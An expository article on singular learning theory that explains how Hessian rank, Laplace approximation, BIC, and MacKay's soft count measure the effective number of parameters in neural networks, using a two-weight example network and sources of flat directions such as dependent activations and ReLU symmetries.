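# Counting the effective parameters of a neural network with singular learning theory

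## What it means for a parameter to be free

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs match data. Large networks have billions of parameters, but many changes to them leave the outputs exactly or almost the same, so a raw count overstates how much of the network is in use. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, gives a better count. Sumio Watanabe founded it for models in which many different parameter settings describe the data equally well. Neural networks are the best-known models of this kind, and a network with two weights is enough to illustrate the basic definitions.

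### A network with two weights

The network multiplies its input x by a weight b and the result by a weight a, so f(x) = abx. It can represent only straight lines through the origin. Its parameter w = (a, b) is a point in the plane, so we can draw its parameter space.

Suppose the data are pairs (x, y) in which y equals cx plus Gaussian noise of variance one, where c is the target slope. For each w, the network defines a Gaussian distribution for y given x, with mean abx and variance one. The loss on one pair is minus the logarithm of this distribution's density at y, which is half the squared error, ½(y − abx)², up to an additive constant.

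The training loss averages this quantity over the n pairs in a data set, while the population loss L(w) averages it over the whole distribution the pairs come from. Only the training loss is available in practice, but the theory is mostly about the population loss. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has brought the theory to deep learning, emphasizes this in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast.

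A minimum is a parameter w₀ with no better parameter nearby. The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), the population loss minus its value at the minimum under study. For the two-weight network it takes one line to work out. The error y − abx equals (c − ab)x plus noise, so if the inputs have mean square 2 (a value that cancels the factor of one half), the population loss is (ab − c)² + ½ and

K(a, b) = (ab − c)².

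Every point with ab = c is a minimum. For c = 1 these points form a hyperbola, and points on it such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) all give the function f(x) = x. For c = 0 the excess loss is a²b², and the minima form a cross made of the a-axis and the b-axis. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same loss as a first example of a singular loss.

The minima form a cross only for the population loss. In any actual sample, noise shifts the best-fitting slope away from zero, by about 0.007 for 10,000 pairs, and the minima of the training loss form a hyperbola that stays close to the axes without crossing them.

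### Regular and singular models

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. The two-weight network is not identifiable, since the parameters (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same distribution.

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change in the parameters, whereas identifiability is a yes-or-no property. The matrix's entry in row i and column j is the average of the product of the log-probability's derivatives with respect to the i-th and j-th parameters. With Gaussian noise of variance one, this reduces to the average over inputs of ∂f/∂wᵢ times ∂f/∂wⱼ. For the two-weight network the derivatives are bx and ax, so the matrix has rows (2b², 2ab) and (2ab, 2a²). Its determinant is 4a²b² − 4a²b² = 0 for all a and b, so there is always a direction that leaves the distribution unchanged to first order. Away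 from the origin that direction is (a, −b), which scales one weight up and the other down by the same small proportion.

The Fisher matrix is closely related to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K, which describes how the loss curves. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) write the Hessian for a network with Gaussian noise as the sum of the Fisher matrix and a term that multiplies the second derivatives of f by the network's remaining error. At a true parameter, one that reproduces the data distribution exactly, the error is zero and the two matrices coincide. Elsewhere they can differ a good deal. With target zero, for example, both rows of the Fisher matrix at (1, 1) are (2, 2), so it is degenerate, while the Hessian there has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and is nondegenerate. Counting parameters with the Hessian therefore requires evaluating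 it at a minimum.

A regular model is identifiable and has a positive definite Fisher matrix at every parameter, so every small step in parameter space changes the distribution to first order. The standard example is linear regression on features that do not duplicate each other. A singular model fails at least one of these conditions. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) instead applies the terms to single parameters and considers only the Fisher matrix. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, applies them to a model together with a data distribution. He calls the pair regular if the population loss has exactly one minimiser and a positive definite Hessian there. The two-weight network is singular under all of these definitions. According to Watanabe, mixture models, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines, matrix factorisations and almost all other models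 that infer hidden structure are singular too.

The condition on the Fisher matrix is the more important of the two. If a model has several isolated copies of its best parameter, each copy sits at the bottom of its own bowl, and the classical formulas still work around it. But if the Fisher matrix is degenerate at a true parameter, the bottom of the bowl is flat in some direction, and the quadratic approximation behind those formulas fails.

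### Why networks are singular

A hidden unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), applies a fixed function (the activation function) and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, so in general there are that many equivalent parameters. If the activation function is tanh, which satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Swaps and sign flips produce separate equivalent parameters with no continuous path of equivalent parameters between them, so by themselves they do not make the Fisher matrix degenerate.

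Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its parameters continuously without changing the function it computes. The ReLU activation function returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the function unchanged. This requires an activation function that scales in the same way, so it fails for tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. Because α varies continuously, the equivalent parameters form a curve. Differentiating along the curve at α = 1 gives a direction made up of the unit's incoming weights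 and bias, unchanged, and its outgoing weights, negated. The network's output has zero derivative in this direction, which is the equivalent of (a, −b) for a larger network. Murfet and colleagues use it to prove that a ReLU network's Fisher matrix is degenerate at every parameter where some hidden unit has a non-zero incoming weight or bias.

Other freedoms appear only at special parameter values. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) compares logistic regression, σ(α + βx) with σ the S-shaped logistic function, to a network with one hidden unit, γ + δσ(α + βx). Logistic regression is identifiable. In the network, setting the outgoing weight δ to zero disconnects the hidden unit, so α and β can take any values without changing the output. If γ = ½, for example, the output is ½ for every α and β.

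Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, works through the complete list for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network has a redundant unit in exactly four situations:

- a unit has zero outgoing weight;
- a unit has zero incoming weight, so that its output is constant and the output bias could do its job;
- two units have identical incoming weights and biases, so that only the sum of their outgoing weights matters;
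- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other, so that only the difference of their outgoing weights matters.

Parameters with none of these features are equivalent only to their swapped and sign-flipped copies. They make up all of the parameter space except a set of zero volume. When a unit is redundant, the equivalent parameters form one connected set. The zero-volume set still matters, because training does not pick parameters at random and, as Farrugia-Roberts argues, may well favour the simpler functions that redundant parameters compute.

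Matrix multiplication also creates directions in parameter space that don't change the network's output. If two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ have no activation function between them, only the product W₂W₁ matters. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g, leaves that product unchanged. The two-weight network is the one-by-one case. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, find the same structure in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention heads compare positions in a text using a query matrix and a key matrix, and in the standard design the comparison depends only on the product of the two. For a head of width 64, g has 64 × 64 = 4,096 adjustable entries, so if both matrices have full rank, a single head contributes 4,096 independent directions that change nothing.

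These lists are not always complete. For tanh networks without redundant units, mathematicians have proved under fairly general conditions that swaps and sign flips account for every equivalence between parameters. But Zhao and colleagues report that ReLU networks can have hidden equivalences beyond swapping and rescaling. The simplest involves a unit that never switches on, so its output is zero for a whole range of weights and biases. The data also matter, since a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image has no effect on the population loss, although it would affect the output on other images.

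In the AXRP interview, Murfet calls the equivalences that come with the architecture, such as ReLU rescaling, boring. They make it easy to see that a network is singular, but if they were the only ones, one could subtract the redundant parameters once and then use classical statistics. Singular learning theory is useful because the amount and kind of redundancy vary across parameter space.

Chatterjee and Sudijono give a reason to doubt the traditional view among statisticians that a lack of identifiability is a defect. They prove that, under mild conditions, if any relationship exists between x and y, the best-fitting network captures some of it. But for every smooth model that meets their identifiability conditions, they prove there is a case where x and y are related and the model can do no better than predict a constant.

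### Bayesian learning with much data

Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability density that describes which parameters are plausible before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter. The posterior is this product, rescaled to total one. With n data points, an excess loss of K(w) multiplies a parameter's density by roughly e^(−nK(w)), so the posterior concentrates around the minima as n grows. In a regular model it becomes a bell curve around a single point, with a width of order 1/√n in every direction, but on the cross it does not. When n = 10,000, the factor is e^(−10,000a²b²). Near (1, 0), b can move only about 0.01 from zero before the density drops to e⁻¹ of its peak, while near the origin a and b can both reach 0.1. Most of the theory's results concern the limit of large n, where the leading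 behaviour depends on the shape of the loss near its minima and not on the details of the prior, as long as the prior is positive.

Watanabe stated the central theorem in a 1999 conference paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, and followed it with a journal article, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). By this theorem, a number called the learning coefficient replaces half the parameter count in the classical formula when the model is singular, and it is never larger than half the parameter count. Over the next decade he developed this into a general theory of singular models, using a technique from algebraic geometry that untangles crossings like the one at the origin, and he published a textbook in 2009. His *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) added a way to estimate the coefficient when the true distribution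 is unknown.

### Two opposite meanings of "free"

In ordinary statistics, a free parameter is one that the fitting procedure may adjust. A straight line with a slope and an intercept has two, and fixing the intercept at zero leaves one. More free parameters make a model more flexible. Levine has this sense in mind when he says that a Bayesian comparison penalizes a larger model for its "extra freedom to fit".

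Writers on singular learning theory call a parameter free when the loss does not depend on it, which is nearly the reverse of the statistical usage. In the AXRP interview, Murfet imagines a loss in ten variables that is a sum of only eight squares, x₁² up to x₈², and says that two free parameters are left, where a statistician would count ten. Liam Carroll's tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (RLCT is another name for the learning coefficient) uses the word in the same way. It says that in simple cases one can throw the "free" parameters away, and the number of "non-free" ones is the effective dimension.

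In singular learning theory, a free direction is a direction or curve in parameter space along which the loss does not change, and a constrained direction is one along which it rises. The effective parameter count is the number of parameters left after discounting the free directions, which is eight in Murfet's example.

A free direction can involve several weights at once. In the two-weight network at (1, 1) with target slope 1, changing either weight alone raises the loss, but the two can change together along the hyperbola ab = 1 without raising it. Subtracting this one free direction from the two weights leaves an effective count of one, which is right because the network's function depends only on its slope, ab.

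When the target slope is zero, which weight is free depends on where the parameter lies on the cross. At (1, 0), a is free and b is constrained. At (0, 1), b is free and a is constrained. At the origin, changing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, so both look free, and discounting both would leave a count of zero. But changing both by t raises the loss to t⁴.

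## How the second-order expansion counts constrained directions

Checking one weight at a time misses constraints on combinations of weights, like the one at the origin of the cross. A network with millions of weights has too many combinations to check individually, but a Taylor expansion covers them all at once by approximating the loss near a point with a polynomial in the step away from that point.

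### Expanding the loss around a minimum

Let δ be a small step away from a minimum w₀. To second order,

K(w₀ + δ) ≈ K(w₀) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient (the vector of first derivatives), H is the Hessian and the error is of order |δ|³. The constant K(w₀) is zero because K measures loss relative to w₀. The gradient is zero too, since otherwise the loss would fall in some direction and w₀ would not be a minimum. The Hessian term is therefore the first that can constrain anything. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same expansion to explain why a network can have fewer effective parameters than its nominal count.

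The Hessian is symmetric, so we can rotate the axes to line up with its eigenvectors. If u₁, …, u_d are the components of the step along these new axes, the cross terms disappear and

K ≈ ½(μ₁u₁² + μ₂u₂² + … + μ_d u_d²).

If the eigenvalue μᵢ is positive, the loss rises quadratically along axis i, so that direction is constrained. If μᵢ is zero, the direction is flat to second order. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian rank r is the number of positive eigenvalues, so it counts the directions constrained at second order.

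For the two-weight network with target slope 1, the Hessian at (1, 1) has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 belongs to the direction (1, 1), along which both weights and the slope ab increase. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to (1, −1), the tangent to the hyperbola of minima. Changing each weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.044 in the first direction and by 0.0001 in the second. The loss still rises slightly in the second direction because the straight tangent line leaves the hyperbola. The loss stays at its minimum along the hyperbola but rises as t⁴ along the tangent, where t is the size of the change in each weight.

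This reading of the eigenvalues works only at a minimum. With target slope 1, the gradient is also zero at the origin, but the eigenvalues there are 2 and −2. The rank is two, even though the loss falls along (1, 1) all the way to the minimum. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports a widespread view that deep networks stop training at points that are not minima, where some eigenvalues are negative. Researchers who measure flatness typically keep only some of the positive eigenvalues. That gives a usable number, but the statistical argument for counting eigenvalues needs all of them to be positive.

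### From eigenvalues to log n

The argument concerns the probability that a Bayesian model gives to the data, averaged over the prior. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the model's free energy, and lower is better. It consists of a fit term, which is the loss of the best parameter summed over the data, and a penalty for spreading the prior over parameters that fit worse. Ignoring sampling noise, the penalty is −log Z, where

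Z = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

and φ is the prior density. Laplace's method approximates this integral in four steps:

1. For large n, the factor e^(−nK) is negligible except near w₀, so replace K with its quadratic approximation and the prior with the constant φ(w₀).
2. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the integral splits into d separate integrals, ∫ e^(−nμᵢuᵢ²/2) duᵢ.
3. Each of these is the area under a bell curve, √(2π/(nμᵢ)).
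4. The product of the eigenvalues is the determinant of H, so multiplying the areas gives Z ≈ φ(w₀)(2π/n)^(d/2)(det H)^(−1/2).

Taking minus the logarithm,

−log Z ≈ (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(w₀).

Only the first term grows with n. Each positive eigenvalue contributes ½ log n to it because the bell curve in that direction narrows as 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 data points makes the curve ten times narrower in each such direction and adds log 10, or about 2.3, per direction. Making an eigenvalue a hundred times larger also adds 2.3, but only once, however much data arrives. For large n, the number of positive eigenvalues therefore matters more than their sizes. The cubic terms dropped in step 1 matter less as n grows, because a typical displacement has length of order 1/√n, so they change nK by order n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n.

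Schwarz (1978) introduced the penalty (d/2) log n in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*. He wanted a way to choose between models of different sizes, such as polynomials of different degrees, because picking the one with the highest likelihood always favours the largest. His rule subtracts ½ log n per parameter from each model's maximum log-likelihood and picks the model with the highest result. Statisticians now call it the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. An earlier rule by Hirotugu Akaike subtracts 1 per parameter, so Schwarz's is stricter from eight data points onwards. Schwarz proved, for a standard family of regular models, that the error in the approximation stays bounded as n grows.

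For neural networks the rule gives absurd results. Take a network with a million parameters that classifies 50,000 images into ten classes. Its BIC penalty is half a million times log 50,000, or about 5.4 million. Random guessing has a total log loss of only 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, so it would get a better BIC score than a network that classified every image perfectly. One problem is that the formula assumes many data points per parameter, but here there are fewer images than parameters. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, identify another problem that more data would not solve. Penalties of this type assume a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, which deep networks do not have. Sun and Nielsen propose the rank of the Fisher matrix as a "local dimensionality" that varies from point to point. At a true parameter, this equals the rank of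 the Hessian.

### When some directions are free

Suppose the loss is quadratic in r directions and does not depend on the other d − r. The integrals over the constrained directions are the same as before. The integrals over the free directions involve only the prior, so they contribute a constant independent of n, and the penalty becomes (r/2) log n. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls this case minimally singular and notes that BIC still works if r replaces d. In Murfet's example with ten variables and eight squares, the penalty drops from 5 log n to 4 log n.

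The free directions may be curved. Near (1, 1) in the two-weight network, we can use the slope s = ab and the weight a as coordinates. The loss is then (s − 1)², which does not depend on a, so the penalty is ½ log n. The t⁴ rise along the straight line does not add to the penalty.

In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao (2026) checked the formula on linear models with Gaussian noise, where the probability of the data has an exact expression. Each model had six parameters, but the data could constrain only r combinations of them. Rao computed the BIC approximation minus the exact log-probability for increasing n and fitted the slope of this difference against log n. If BIC counts 6 − r parameters too many, the slope should be −(6 − r)/2. In one representative run, the fitted slope was −2.50 for r = 1, −1.49 for r = 3 and 0.07 for r = 6. With r in place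 of six in the penalty, every slope was between 0.01 and 0.07.

Rao also wrote one model in two ways, using either three or six columns of numbers to describe the same three-dimensional subspace. The exact log-probabilities were nearly equal, −297.53 and −297.76, but the BIC scores were −293.80 and −301.75. BIC heavily penalised the second version for redundant columns that hardly affected how well the model predicted the data. In linear models like these, the loss is exactly quadratic and doesn't change at all along the free directions, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but can't show whether a neural network's directions divide as cleanly into constrained and free ones.

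### What goes wrong when the determinant is zero

If any eigenvalue is zero, so is det H, and Laplace's formula gives an infinite Z. This happens because the bell curve in step 3 becomes a horizontal line of height 1 when μᵢ = 0, and the area under that line is infinite. The true Z is at most 1, because e^(−nK) never exceeds 1 near a minimum and the prior has total weight 1. The infinity comes from step 1, which replaced the loss with its quadratic part and the prior with a constant, even far from w₀.

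Schwarz's proof fails for the same reason. It bounds the log-likelihood near its peak above and below by two quadratics, each with the same curvature in every direction, and computes the integral for each. One quadratic is steeper than the largest eigenvalue requires, and the other is shallower than the smallest requires. The shallower one always exists in Schwarz's models because every eigenvalue is positive. If an eigenvalue is zero, the shallower quadratic would have to be flat, and its integral wouldn't show how Z shrinks with n.

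How much a flat direction contributes to the coefficient of log n depends on the loss beyond second order. A free direction adds nothing, while a direction along which the loss rises at fourth order or higher can add between zero and one half. The Hessian is the same in both cases. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, half the Hessian's rank gives the right coefficient only when the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms.

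A common way to avoid a zero determinant is to add a small number, such as 0.001, to every eigenvalue. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introductory essay on singular learning theory, warns against this because the zero eigenvalues carry information about the network. In the formula for −log Z, the change makes every direction contribute ½ log n, including directions in which the loss never changes, so the penalty goes back to (d/2) log n.

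A Gaussian prior also makes the integral finite, but without this side effect. Let the prior be a bell curve centred on w₀ with precision ρ, meaning that its variance is 1/ρ in every direction. It adds ½ρuᵢ² to the exponent once, whereas the repair adds its small number n times, once for each data point. Direction i then contributes

½ log(1 + nμᵢ/ρ)

to the penalty. This is exactly zero when μᵢ = 0, and it grows as ½ log n when μᵢ is positive.

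### MacKay's soft count

The rank counts an eigenvalue of 0.01 the same as an eigenvalue of 100, although ten data points may tightly constrain the direction with eigenvalue 100 and barely constrain the other. The physicist David MacKay used a count that reflects this difference in *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992), building on earlier work by Stephen Gull. MacKay was fitting a smooth curve to noisy points using a fixed set of basis functions, 60 in one example. A strong prior on their coefficients made the curve too smooth, and a weak one let it follow the noise. To find the right strength, MacKay needed to know how many coefficients the data determined.

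In our notation, the answer is

γ = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α), with α = ρ/n.

The prior has variance 1/ρ in each direction, and the data reduce it to 1/(nμᵢ + ρ). The term μᵢ/(μᵢ + α) is the fraction of the variance that the data remove. It is close to 1 when the direction is determined mostly by the data and close to 0 when it is determined mostly by the prior.

MacKay relates γ to the rule for estimating a variance from N measurements. When we also have to estimate the mean, we divide by N − 1, because fitting the mean absorbs some of the noise. Each well-determined parameter likewise absorbs about one unit of noise, so at the most probable noise level, the squared misfit in units of the noise variance is N − γ. Parameters that the prior determines absorb little noise, so we subtract γ rather than the total number of parameters.

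The count also follows from the penalty under a Gaussian prior. Differentiating ½ log(1 + nμᵢ/ρ) with respect to log n gives half of μᵢ/(μᵢ + α), so the penalty's slope against log n is γ/2 at any n and approaches r/2 as n grows.

For four eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the rank is 4, while γ depends on α:

| Eigenvalue | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.01 | Share at α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
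| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| γ (sum) | 2.41 | 3.49 | 3.99 |

With the prior fixed, each column corresponds to a hundred times more data than the one before. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) note in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that γ never exceeds the rank at a minimum of the loss. It approaches the rank as α goes to zero. A zero eigenvalue contributes nothing at any α, so γ, like the rank, misses directions that only higher-order terms constrain. Both are zero at the origin of the cross.

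Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived MacKay's count for deep networks under the name effective dimensionality. They trained a small classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points and computed all the eigenvectors of its Hessian. The loss looked constant in a random plane within the 2,000 least-determined directions. A step about half as long as the parameter vector, taken along the 500 directions with the smallest eigenvalues, did not change any point's label. A step about a hundred times shorter along the three directions with the largest eigenvalues substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

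This does not show that 2,000 directions are free. Maddox and colleagues report that the loss eventually rises in these directions too, though only after steps much longer than the parameter vector. They also used the training loss, which can leave directions undetermined because data are scarce. By their theorem, a linear model with 2,181 parameters and 1,000 data points has at least 1,181 directions that the data do not constrain. More data could constrain some of these directions.

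Maddox and colleagues then applied the count to double descent, in which a model's test loss falls, rises and falls again as the model gets larger. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, effective dimensionality fell with width and closely followed the test loss. This is good evidence that the largest eigenvalues carry information about performance on new data. It is weaker evidence about how many parameters the networks use, because the count included only 100 eigenvalues and so could not exceed 100, even for a network with millions of parameters.

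*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) applies this count to training in which the parameters can move only within a random subspace. The sum must then equal the dimension of the subspace, which determines α.

### Changing coordinates

Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation, because rescaling a network's weights changes the Hessian's eigenvalues and therefore γ. In the two-weight network with target slope 1, the non-zero eigenvalue at a minimum (a, b) is 2(a² + b²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the function f(x) = x. With α = 1, γ is 0.80 at the first point and 0.995 at the second, while the Hessian's rank is 1 at both.

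This is the basis of a well-known objection to the idea that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues prove in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian is not zero. In a deep network, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The rescaled network makes the same predictions, so sharpness measured in this way cannot by itself explain generalisation.

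Measuring the total volume of the low-loss region doesn't avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and non-zero weights in both layers, the connected region of low loss around any minimum has infinite volume because it extends infinitely along the rescaling curves.

Suppose we change coordinates from w to v, with w = g(v). Let H be the Hessian of the loss in w, and let J be the matrix of first derivatives of g. By the chain rule, the Hessian in v is JᵀHJ plus a term that multiplies the gradient of the loss by the second derivatives of g. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the Hessian in v there is JᵀHJ.

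If J is invertible, the new Hessian can have different eigenvalues but has the same rank. A step δ in the new coordinates corresponds to the step Jδ in the old ones, so δ is flat exactly when Jδ is. Since J is invertible, it matches the flat directions one to one, and their number stays the same. This argument requires the gradient to be zero. For example, the function L(w) = w has second derivative 0 everywhere, but substituting w = v + v² gives second derivative 2. J must also be invertible. Substituting w = v³, whose derivative is zero at v = 0, turns w² into v⁶, which has no second-order term there.

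Defenders of eigenvalue-based measures reply that training happens in one particular set of coordinates. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, depend on the actual Hessian, not on a coordinate-free substitute. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes that rescaling changes gradients too, so the same objection would count against training by gradient descent. Both replies are reasonable for explaining how a network trains, but they don't justify using the eigenvalues to measure the learned function's complexity, because rescaling changes the eigenvalues without changing the function.

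*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that does not change under rescaling, based on how evenly the eigenvalues are spread, but it still varies under non-linear changes of coordinates. The paper adds that invariance is necessary but does not guarantee that a measure will predict generalisation. The learning coefficient is invariant under every smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, so Muta and Imaizumi present it as a new notion of flatness.

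The rank is also invariant, but it is hard to measure because it depends on which eigenvalues are exactly zero, and numerical calculations produce many that are only close to zero. The soft count doesn't require deciding which eigenvalues are exactly zero, but it depends on α and on the coordinates.

The formula JᵀHJ also shows why the rank drops at the origin of the cross. The two-weight network reparameterises a model with a single parameter, the slope s, through the map s = ab. With target slope 0, the loss is s², so its second derivative H is 2. The map's derivatives with respect to a and b are b and a, so J is the row (b, a). Dinh and colleagues note that the formula still holds for maps like this one, which have no inverse. The Hessian therefore has rank one at every point of the cross except the origin, where both derivatives are zero and so the Hessian is zero.

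## Where flat directions come from inside a network

The two-weight network has a flat direction because its loss depends on a and b only through the slope ab. Any network's loss likewise depends on the weights only through the outputs. At a perfect fit, we can therefore find the flat directions by looking for weight changes that do not alter the outputs to first order.

### The Hessian as a Gram matrix

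For a network with one output f(x), the loss on a pair (x, y) is ½(y − f)². Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is (f − y) ∂f/∂wᵢ, and differentiating again with respect to wⱼ gives

(∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ) + (f − y) ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ.

The Hessian is the average of this expression over all pairs. At a perfect fit, f(x) equals the mean of y at every input x, so the errors f − y average to zero at each input and the second term drops out:

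Hᵢⱼ = average over x of (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ).

This is the Fisher matrix again. It is a Gram matrix, meaning its entries are the inner products of a list of vectors. Each parameter has one vector, which contains the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter at every input. If the network has several outputs, each vector contains the derivatives of all of them.

For a direction v, the Gram form gives

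vᵀHv = average over x of (v₁ ∂f/∂w₁ + … + v_d ∂f/∂w_d)².

The sum in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as the parameters move along v. Its square is never negative, so the average of the square is zero only if the rate is zero at essentially every input. A zero eigenvalue therefore corresponds to a parameter change that alters no output to first order.

The rank of H is the number of linearly independent vectors in the list. In the two-weight network, the vectors are bx and ax. These are multiples of each other, so the rank is one, except at the origin, where both vectors are zero and the rank is zero. For a network with k outputs and a sample of n inputs, each vector has nk entries, so the rank is at most nk. With a million parameters, ten outputs and 1,000 inputs, the rank is at most 10,000, so at least 990,000 eigenvalues are zero whatever the network's structure. The zeros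 that remain with unlimited data are more informative about that structure.

To find them, consider a weight Wᵢⱼ from unit j in one layer to unit i in the next. Let aⱼ(x) be the output of unit j, called its activation, and let gᵢ(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to the total input of unit i. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢ(x) aⱼ(x).

Researchers call gᵢ the gradient passed back to unit i because training software computes it by working backwards from the output. Bushnaq and colleagues use this product to trace flat directions to linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLUs that are active on the same inputs. They do not expect these sources to account for all the redundancy in a real network.

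### Linearly dependent activations

Suppose that on every input the activation of unit 3 is the sum of the activations of units 1 and 2. If we raise a next-layer unit's weights from units 1 and 2 by t and lower its weight from unit 3 by t, its total input stays the same. The network therefore computes the same function for every t, so this direction is free as well as flat. We can make this change separately for each unit in the next layer, so one linear dependence gives one free direction for each of those units.

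Suppose a layer of width 10 feeds 5 units, but its activations span only 7 dimensions. The layer has 50 outgoing weights. Its activations have three independent linear dependences, and each gives one free direction for each of the 5 units, so 15 of the 50 directions are free. The remaining 35 match the number of outgoing weights the layer would have if its width were 7.

A bias is a weight from an extra unit whose activation is always 1, so a unit with constant output is linearly dependent on that extra unit. Three of the four kinds of redundant tanh unit that Farrugia-Roberts lists are therefore cases of linear dependence: constant units, identical units and units that are exact negatives of each other.

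The activations of a trained network are rarely exactly dependent. If they vary along some direction with a typical size of 0.01, changing the corresponding weight by 1 changes the next unit's input by about 0.01 and the loss by on the order of 0.0001. The eigenvalue is small but not zero, and whether the direction counts as an effective parameter depends on how large a change in the loss we treat as noise.

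The freedom also holds only for inputs that satisfy the dependence, and an unfamiliar input may not. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks all weights, pushes the unused combinations of weights towards zero. The network's output therefore changes little when an unfamiliar input activates them.

### Linearly dependent gradients

Suppose the gradients passed back to two units are equal for every network input and output. Then raising the first unit's total input slightly and lowering the second's by the same amount doesn't change the network's outputs to first order. We can make this change through the weights from any unit in the previous layer, so one dependence among the gradients gives one flat direction for each unit in that layer, or ten in the layer where 10 units feed 5.

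Moving along these directions can still change the output, because the gradients change as the weights move. Take the network tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x) with both weights equal to 1. Raising w₁ alone by 0.1 changes the output at x = 1 by 0.039. Raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 changes it by only 0.0064. With steps ten times smaller, the first change shrinks about tenfold and the second about a hundredfold. If the network starts at a perfect fit, the loss along the second direction rises as the fourth power of the step, so the Hessian is zero in that direction. By contrast, raising one outgoing weight of these units and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output exactly the same, because the two activations are identical.

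The two counts can overlap. If the 10-to-5 layer has three dependences among its activations and one among its gradients, the activations give 15 flat directions and the gradients give 10, but three directions appear in both counts. The total is therefore 22 of the layer's 50 directions. The remaining 28 equal seven independent activations times four independent gradients.

### ReLUs that are active on the same inputs

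A ReLU is active when its total input is positive. If several ReLUs in a layer are active on exactly the same inputs, they act together as a linear map that is either on or off. We can mix them by multiplying their incoming weights by an invertible matrix C and their outgoing weights by C⁻¹. The network's outputs stay the same as long as the mixing does not change which inputs activate each unit.

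A group of s such units gives s² free directions, one for each entry of C, provided their incoming weights are linearly independent. The s diagonal entries correspond to the rescalings that every ReLU network has, and the others are extra. If a layer of ten ReLUs consists of a group of four, a group of three and three units on their own, it has 16 + 9 + 3 = 28 free directions, of which ten are rescalings. If all ten units are active on the same inputs, the layer has 100 free directions.

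Attention heads in a transformer can be redundant in the same way. When two heads in a layer always attend to the same positions, Bushnaq and colleagues count 2h² extra free directions for heads of width h, or 8,192 for width 64. They do not expect exact matches to be common in real models. If two ReLUs differ on only a few inputs, mixing them changes the loss only slightly, so the directions are nearly free.

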